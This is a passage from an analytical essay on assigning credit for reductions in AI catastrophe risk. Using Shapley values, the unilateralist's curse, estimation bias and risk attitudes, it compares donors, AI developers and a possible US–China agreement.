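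The individual shares can also add up to less than the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If one of them hadn't, the other still would have, so the counterfactual effect of each was zero. In another example, ten people each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first copy does all the damage. None of the ten makes a difference, because the other nine would have published anyway. Five AI companies can each use the same reasoning to call the industry's risk "unavoidable".

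Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which divides a joint result so that the parts always add up to the whole. To calculate it, imagine the actors joining one at a time, in every possible order:

*Shapley value of an actor = the average, over all orders, of what the actor adds at the moment it joins*

Two developers can join in two orders. In either order, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 15 points. Each developer is second in one of the orders, so each gets an average of 7.5 points.

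The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total among actors that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, equivalent actors get equal shares, an actor that never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for a project with two parts equal the sum of the shares for each part. The table applies it to three cases in which two developers both act and the risk falls by 15 points.

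| What it takes | Counterfactual effect of each | Sum | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must hold back | 15 points | 30 points | 7.5 points |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Each removes half the risk at stake | 7.5 points | 15 points | 7.5 points |

The Shapley value is the same in all three rows, but a developer considering withdrawal would face a very different choice in each. Withdrawing would add 15 points of risk in the first case and none in the second. The Shapley value divides the credit among the developers, but each of them also needs the counterfactual effect to decide what to do.

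Actors with different roles get different shares. Suppose a deal between the United States and China removes 35 points, a coalition of middle powers would remove 5 more by closing gaps in the deal, and neither has any effect unless both superpowers join. If we average each actor's added contribution over the six orders in which the three could join, the United States and China each get about 19.2 points and the coalition gets 1.7, for a total of 40. Their counterfactual effects would be 40, 40 and 5, which add up to 85.

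Real estimates have the same problem. Lifland estimates that his four other plans would lower takeover risk by 15, 20, 25 and 47 percentage points compared with a race. These reductions add up to 107 points, which is more than the 75% risk he gives for a race. The plans are alternatives, so the world can get only one of the reductions.

Prices per basis point can also mislead when several parties have to pay. In Sempere's example, saving a life takes four parties, each of which spends $5,000. Each can say that it saved a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000 in total. Reducing AI risk by a basis point may likewise require a donor to fund research, a company to use it and a government to enforce its use. If each spends $100 million, each can report a price of $100 million, but the total cost is $300 million.

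Shapley values have their own weakness, because they depend on how an evaluator divides the world into actors. If the second developer can hold back only with its government's approval, there are three necessary parties instead of two. The first developer's share then falls from 7.5 points to 5, although it does the same thing as before.

The Shapley value can lead a donor to the wrong choice when another donor has already committed money, so *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes too far in calling it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for one project worth 15 units, or each can pay for a separate project worth 10. The separate projects are better, with a total of 20, and a donor who compares Shapley values (7.5 for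 the joint project, 10 for a separate one) will choose correctly. But if one donor has already given $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back, the other can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding a separate project. A donor who still compares 7.5 with 10 will wrongly choose the separate project.

### The unilateralist's curse

An actor's power to cause harm can be much greater than its power to prevent it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member judges independently whether the step would do good. Even if they all mean well and are right on average, the most optimistic of them decides for the whole group. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, and a single landowner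 did so in 1859.

If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, then

*probability that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.*

For five actors with a 10% chance each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For ten it is 65%.

If one of the five actors rules the step out for good, the probability that somebody takes it falls from 41% to 34%, a reduction of 6.6 percentage points. If the same actor decides to go ahead, the probability rises to 100%, an increase of 59 points, which is nine times the reduction. The five possible reductions add up to 33 points, less than the 41 that all five actors would remove together, because each actor's restraint matters only if none of the others goes ahead.

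These figures are probabilities that someone takes the dangerous step, which may not end in catastrophe. If releasing a certain model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, one developer's restraint would lower the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 basis points, and a decision to release would raise it by 59.

The curse also works in reverse when every member has to agree. Bostrom and colleagues give as examples treaties that all signatories must ratify and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If each of five countries independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good treaty, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing. The middle-power treaty partly avoids this problem because it takes effect once its members together reach a certain size, so no single country can block it, whereas either country can block a US–China agreement.

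Actors who know about the curse can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize most, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, a developer could ask what a release would probably be worth if every other developer had considered one and decided against it. In one version of their model, an actor on its own should go ahead whenever it expects any benefit, but when there are four actors, each should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

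For this reason, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all collective action. But a company in a race may know how to correct for the curse and still not do so. The model also covers only honest mistakes, and commercial pressure adds to them.

Discouraging actors from going ahead alone also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Someone who resigns as Jacob Coxon did also acts without colleagues' agreement, so a rule against acting alone would discourage warnings as well as reckless releases.

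The 41% is also too high if the actors' errors are related. AI companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes. If their judgments always agreed, the probability would stay at 10%.

### Biases in the estimates

People who estimate the effect of an action usually favor it already. Plan A rates itself the safest of five plans. The Effective Institutions Project concluded that its findings "strongly" supported a new approach to reform that it planned to pursue itself. Either could still be right, since people tend to work on what they believe in. But people who think a kind of work is useless seldom publish models of it, so the available figures come mostly from supporters.

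Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes the bias worse, for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to overpay. Suppose ten projects would each remove 10 microdooms, and an evaluator's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The project that looks best will typically appear to remove about 50 microdooms, so a donor who funds it will get much less than the estimate, even if the evaluator favored none of the projects. The expected shortfall grows as the donor compares more projects.

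Many of the estimates also assume that the effect is positive. The three career models leave out research that speeds up AI development, Sempere counts only the good part of the field's work, and the institution ranking excludes campaigns that backfire. A large enough chance of harm would cancel these effects or make them negative.

Multiplying an uncertain effect by a huge number of future people makes these errors harder to notice. One reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumed that 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the galaxy and calculated that each second of a median researcher's work could be worth about 10²² lives. The reader also gave reasons to expect far less: most papers have little influence, somebody else might have written them later, and few have lasting effects.

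Some of the figures in the table are probably too low. Cotra's was a deliberately conservative lower bound, and Shulman and Thornley chose their 10 basis points as a minimum. Applying the same discount to every row would therefore correct some estimates and make others worse.

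## The size at which one actor's effect is no longer small

An actor with a fair estimate of its effect still has to decide whether to rank its options by expected value alone. Under the smallness premise, it may do so if its effect is small compared with the total at stake. Bets are the easiest way to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a community of donors has a fixed total of money, and its members can make even-money bets, which win or lose the same amount, with a 51% chance of winning. If 100 donors each stake 1% of the total on independent bets, then

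*average gain = 100 × 1% × (51% − 49%) = 2%*

*standard deviation = √100 × 1% = 10%.*

If the community stakes everything on one bet, the average gain is also 2%, but the standard deviation is 100% and the chance of losing all the money is 49%. With 100 bets, the chance of losing more than a fifth of the money is about 1%. Each of the 100 donors can therefore ignore the spread of their own bet and consider only the average gain.

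Tomasik (2013) applies this reasoning to charity. Sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, so people who give to large charities should be roughly risk neutral. He recommends that the backers of a new charity be risk averse if there are only a few of them, because its first donations determine whether it survives. If it has many possible backers, their individual risks matter less, since a few of them will probably do well.

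The bets have to be independent, though, and donors' fortunes tend to rise and fall together. Tomasik cites a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that charities have plenty of money when the stock market does well and too little when it does badly. In 2008–2009, donations to Yale fell by 28% while the market fell by 38%. If every pair of the 100 bets has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 10% to 33%, and dividing the money among more donors can't bring it below 32%. So a small donor has to consider how much risk the whole community should take, because their losses will tend to come when other donors are losing too.

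Tomasik doubts that this effect is large and still thinks altruists should be much closer to risk neutral than most investors. The effect may be larger for AI safety than for other causes. For example, a fall in the value of AI companies could at once reduce giving by the OpenAI Foundation and by donors who work at those companies.

### The largest acceptable stake

How much the spread matters depends on how quickly additional money loses its value. A common assumption is that value rises with the logarithm of the total, so that every doubling is worth the same. The diminishing-returns model of safety careers has this shape. With a logarithmic valuation, an even-money bet of a share *f* of the total is acceptable if the probability of winning is at least

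*−ln(1 − f) ÷ [ln(1 + f) − ln(1 − f)].*

| Share of the total at stake | Probability of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.25% |
| 4% | 51% |
| 10% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 78% |
| everything | 100% |

A 51% bet is therefore acceptable only up to a stake of about 4%. The average gain is 2% of the stake, while the penalty for the spread is roughly half the square of the stake, so the two are equal at 4%. The best stake is 2%, where the gain exceeds the penalty by the most.

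The 4% limit depends on the odds of winning and on how fast value levels off. With a 60% chance of winning, the limit would be about 39% of the total. If value levelled off about twice as fast as the logarithm, the limit for a 51% bet would be 2%, and if it levelled off half as fast, the limit would be around 8%. A risk-neutral actor, for whom value does not level off at all, has no limit and would stake everything on a 51% bet. If it did so ten times in a row, its average result would be 22% above where it started, but it would have a 99.9% chance of ending with nothing.

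### There is only one world

The community with 100 bets usually ends up fairly near its average because the wins offset the losses. Work to prevent extinction has no such offset because it all affects a single outcome. If 10,000 gifts each remove one microdoom, together they lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, but the catastrophe still either happens or it doesn't.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail to justify maximizing expected value, partly because they assume an infinite series of independent choices, which nobody makes. He instead justifies it by the uncertainty people already have about everything they are not deciding.

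For example, many people refuse a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10. But suppose someone's wealth already varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $200. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) shows that for some common shapes of this background risk, accepting the toss never gives a worse chance of reaching any given level of wealth than refusing does, and gives a better chance of reaching some levels. Economists call this stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, however much they dislike risk.

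Real background risks are often far larger than $200. If a person has $100,000 in a stock index fund, the daily change in its value has a standard deviation of about $1,000. Even so, 71% of clients at a US bank, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, turned down a hypothetical coin toss to win $550 or lose $500. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such bets either judge each one in isolation or violate dominance.

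By the same method, if the background follows a two-sided exponential distribution, the 51% bet becomes dominant once the background's standard deviation reaches about 35 times the stake. The background must be independent of the bet. It must also leave a substantial chance of very large losses, unless there is a floor below which wealth cannot fall.

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to good works, such as a project with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. On average, the project does good if the chance of saving the two lives is above 25%. If the person deciding is unsure how much good there is in the rest of the world, with a 95% range as wide as the value of 1,000 lives, the project dominates doing nothing once that chance exceeds about 25.2%. In cases like this, nearly every reasonable attitude to risk leads to the same choice as maximizing expected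 value.

This justifies risk neutrality better for the donor who buys malaria nets than for the donor who removes one microdoom. Tarsney also proves that dominance is harder to achieve when the expected benefit depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. His method can be used to compare a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone with a certainty of saving 8,300 lives. If the background has the same shape as in his example, the long shot can dominate only if the background's 95% range is at least 50 billion lives wide. Tarsney thinks people who care about the total value in the world should be very uncertain how much there is, so some of them might have a range that wide. For everyone else, he would say the long shot is permissible but not required, even if its expected value is higher.

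### Large changes in probability

There is a simpler reason for risk neutrality about catastrophe, and it applies to actors of any size. Suppose there are only two outcomes and the actor can't change how good either of them is:

*expected value = (1 − risk) × value without catastrophe + risk × value with catastrophe*

In an expected-value calculation, every percentage point of risk removed adds the same value, whether it is the first or the thirty-fifth. A deal that removes 35 percentage points is therefore worth 350,000 times as much as a gift that removes one microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Valuing outcomes logarithmically would change the difference in value between catastrophe and no catastrophe, and so how much money each reduction is worth, but not the ratio.

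Suppose the risk is 50% and a government can choose between two programs. One is certain to remove 10 percentage points. The other has an even chance of removing 21 points and otherwise achieves nothing. The first leaves a 40% risk of catastrophe and the second leaves 39.5%, so the second is better, even though it fails half the time. Many people would sensibly take $10 million over a coin toss for $21 million, because a second $10 million would improve their lives less than the first. A government that only wants to avoid the catastrophe has no such reason to prefer the first program.

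So an effect of many percentage points is not in itself a reason to give up risk neutrality about reducing risk. The reasons to do so are that an actor that powerful may change the outcomes as well as their probabilities, that its costs may affect a whole economy, and that rivals may react. Some theories of rational choice also reject the formula itself.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows a rational person to care more about what happens if things go badly. With two outcomes, the calculation is

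*value = value of the worse outcome + w(chance of the better outcome) × difference between them.*

For a cautious person, the function *w* gives a value lower than the actual probability. If *w* squares the probability, for instance, an 80% chance counts as 64%.

With squared weights, the value of a large reduction in risk is no longer proportional to its size. Lowering the risk from 50% to 15% raises the weight on survival from 0.25 to 0.7225, an increase of 0.4725, compared with 0.35 under ordinary expected value. Removing a microdoom has its normal value when the risk is 50%, 1.7 times that value at 15%, and almost twice that value at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

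This does not affect the choice between the government's two programs. Tarsney notes that Buchak's theory, like the other widely discussed alternatives to expected utility, respects dominance. If two programs differ only in the total risk of catastrophe they leave, the one that leaves less risk is better under all of these theories.

They can still disagree about how risk reduction compares with other ways of doing good. Suppose the future has a 10% chance of catastrophe, worth 0, an 80% chance of an ordinary outcome, worth 100, and a 10% chance of an excellent one, worth 200. Moving one percentage point from catastrophe to ordinary adds 1 to the expected value, as does moving one from ordinary to excellent. With squared weights, the first change adds 1.81 and the second only 0.21, so a cautious actor would prefer preventing catastrophes to improving a world that is already going well.

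Caution can also favor extinction over survival if some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 70% chance of leading to a good future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40. Squaring the 70% to reflect caution lowers the value of survival to −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, so extinction looks slightly better. *Should longtermists recommend hastening…* finds that risk aversion sometimes leads people who prioritize the long-run future to recommend hastening human extinction. Many readers will think this refutes the underlying ethics, but the paper takes no position on whether it does.

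### Caring about one's own difference

A donor may be cautious in another way, by wanting to be fairly sure that their own gift achieves something. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor called Evie who has $1,000. Spending it on reducing extinction risk does the most good on average, but perhaps only because of a one in a trillion trillion chance that it saves humanity. Giving it to a health charity would very probably do a modest amount of good. Donors like Evie often choose the health charity and explain this as risk aversion.

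The explanation works only if actors dislike the risk of making no difference themselves. An actor who instead dislikes risk in how the world turns out may have even more reason to prevent catastrophes, though they could also have less. Saying that Evie may ignore tiny probabilities doesn't help, because the chance that her $1,000 is decisive is tiny, but the probability of extinction could be large.

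Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that this kind of caution can make the world worse. The table gives the value of the world after each choice. It uses 1 for a small bonus whose size Greaves and colleagues don't specify.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

If a donor does nothing, the world's value will be 0 or 10, with equal chances. Option A adds 10 in either case, while option B adds 21 in the first case and nothing in the second. A donor who wants a reliable effect may therefore prefer A. But the world ends up at 10 or 20 under A and at 10 or 21 under B, with equal chances, so B is better for everyone except a donor who wants to be sure of having helped. A donor who values the difference they make by its square root will choose A until B's larger improvement reaches 40.

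The same caution can lead a group to a worse outcome. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed, so if both men choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives without any harm. If each wants to be sure of his own effect, both choose the safe project, and together they still save four lives but do the small harm twice.

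They could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together, but then it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them. If it includes everyone, the difference it makes is close to the total good in the world, and the special concern with making a difference has largely disappeared.

This form of caution affects the smallest actors most. A gift that removes one microdoom will almost certainly change nothing, while a deal that removes 35 percentage points has better than a one in three chance of preventing the catastrophe. A cautious donor might therefore leave existential risk to governments. If enough donors did so, they would give up a reduction in risk they all wanted.

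### From a donor to a treaty

A $10 million grant is about half a percent of the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders are expected to spend in 2026, according to Manifund's list. If the value of total spending rises with its logarithm, the donor should be almost risk neutral, accepting an even-money bet of the $10 million if the chance of winning is above 50.1%. The OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million is 14% of the total, and betting it would require a 53% chance of winning. Betting the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit would require a 64% chance.

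A funder can thus be very large within its field while its effect on the probability of catastrophe is still small. It should be cautious about losing its money, because the field relies on it, but it can be risk-neutral when choosing grants. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion would be no more than about 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million, because he could not find enough excellent charities. By that estimate, a one in 1,000 chance of $1 billion is worth at most about half as much as a certain $1 million.

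A safety rule mostly changes the probability of catastrophe, so a developer can compare rules by how much risk they remove, provided it accounts for how rivals will respond. Releasing a powerful model may also change how good the world is if catastrophe is avoided, so the choice depends on how the developer weighs that benefit against the risk. Suppose a release would make the world 20% better if it went well, but had a 10% chance of destroying everything of value. The expected value is 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 times the present value, so a risk-neutral developer would release the model. A developer that weighted the good outcome by the square of its probability would get 0.81 × 1.2, or about 0.97, and would hold back. If the developer valued outcomes logarithmically, no benefit could justify the release, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

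Such a developer is risking the whole world, and there are no similar worlds over which a bad result could be averaged out. Even if everyone agrees on the probabilities, whether the release is worth the risk can depend on how one values the outcomes. The developer's own valuation is a poor guide for the rest of the world, because it keeps much of the profit if the release goes well, while everyone shares the loss if it goes badly.

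A state's costs can be large enough to change prices and incomes. This matters less than one might expect for the sums under discussion. If welfare is logarithmic in income, giving up 5% of GDP reduces welfare by only 2.6% more per dollar than giving up a tiny amount. The figure rises to 9% at Jones's 15.8% of GDP and 39% at half of GDP. Over this range, diminishing returns to further spending are probably a bigger problem.

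Economists derive the price of a life from small risks, so it is less reliable at this scale. At Jones's $10 million per life, removing 35 percentage points of risk would be worth $3.5 million to each person, or about 41 years of American GDP per person, which hardly anyone could pay. A 35-point reduction still improves the chance of survival 35 times as much as a one-point reduction, but the amount people are willing to pay can't rise in proportion.

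A state's actions can also provoke reactions that a donor's would not. Suppose an American policy would lower the risk by 6 percentage points if China did not respond, and raise it by 4 points if China responded by racing. The policy would reduce the expected risk only if the chance of that response was below 60%. A private grant for the same kind of work might provoke no response from China, so scaling up its effect in proportion to budget could suggest that a national program would lower the risk when it would actually raise it.

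A US–China agreement would bring some of the most important rivals inside, but it would change the good outcome most of all, for instance by delaying medical advances or concentrating power. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, a risk-neutral actor can calculate how much worse the good outcome could become before the agreement did more harm than good:

*largest acceptable loss = risk removed ÷ (1 − remaining risk)*

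The table uses Kokotajlo's rough figures and then applies the same 70% relative cut to two lower estimates of the risk.

| Risk without a deal | Risk with a deal | Largest acceptable loss in the good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 41% |
| 10% | 3% | 7.2% |
| 0.38% | 0.11% | 0.27% |

With a 50% baseline probability of catastrophe, the agreement would be worth having even if it made a world without catastrophe a third worse. With the superforecasters' probability of extinction as the baseline, it would do net harm if it made that world even 0.3% worse.
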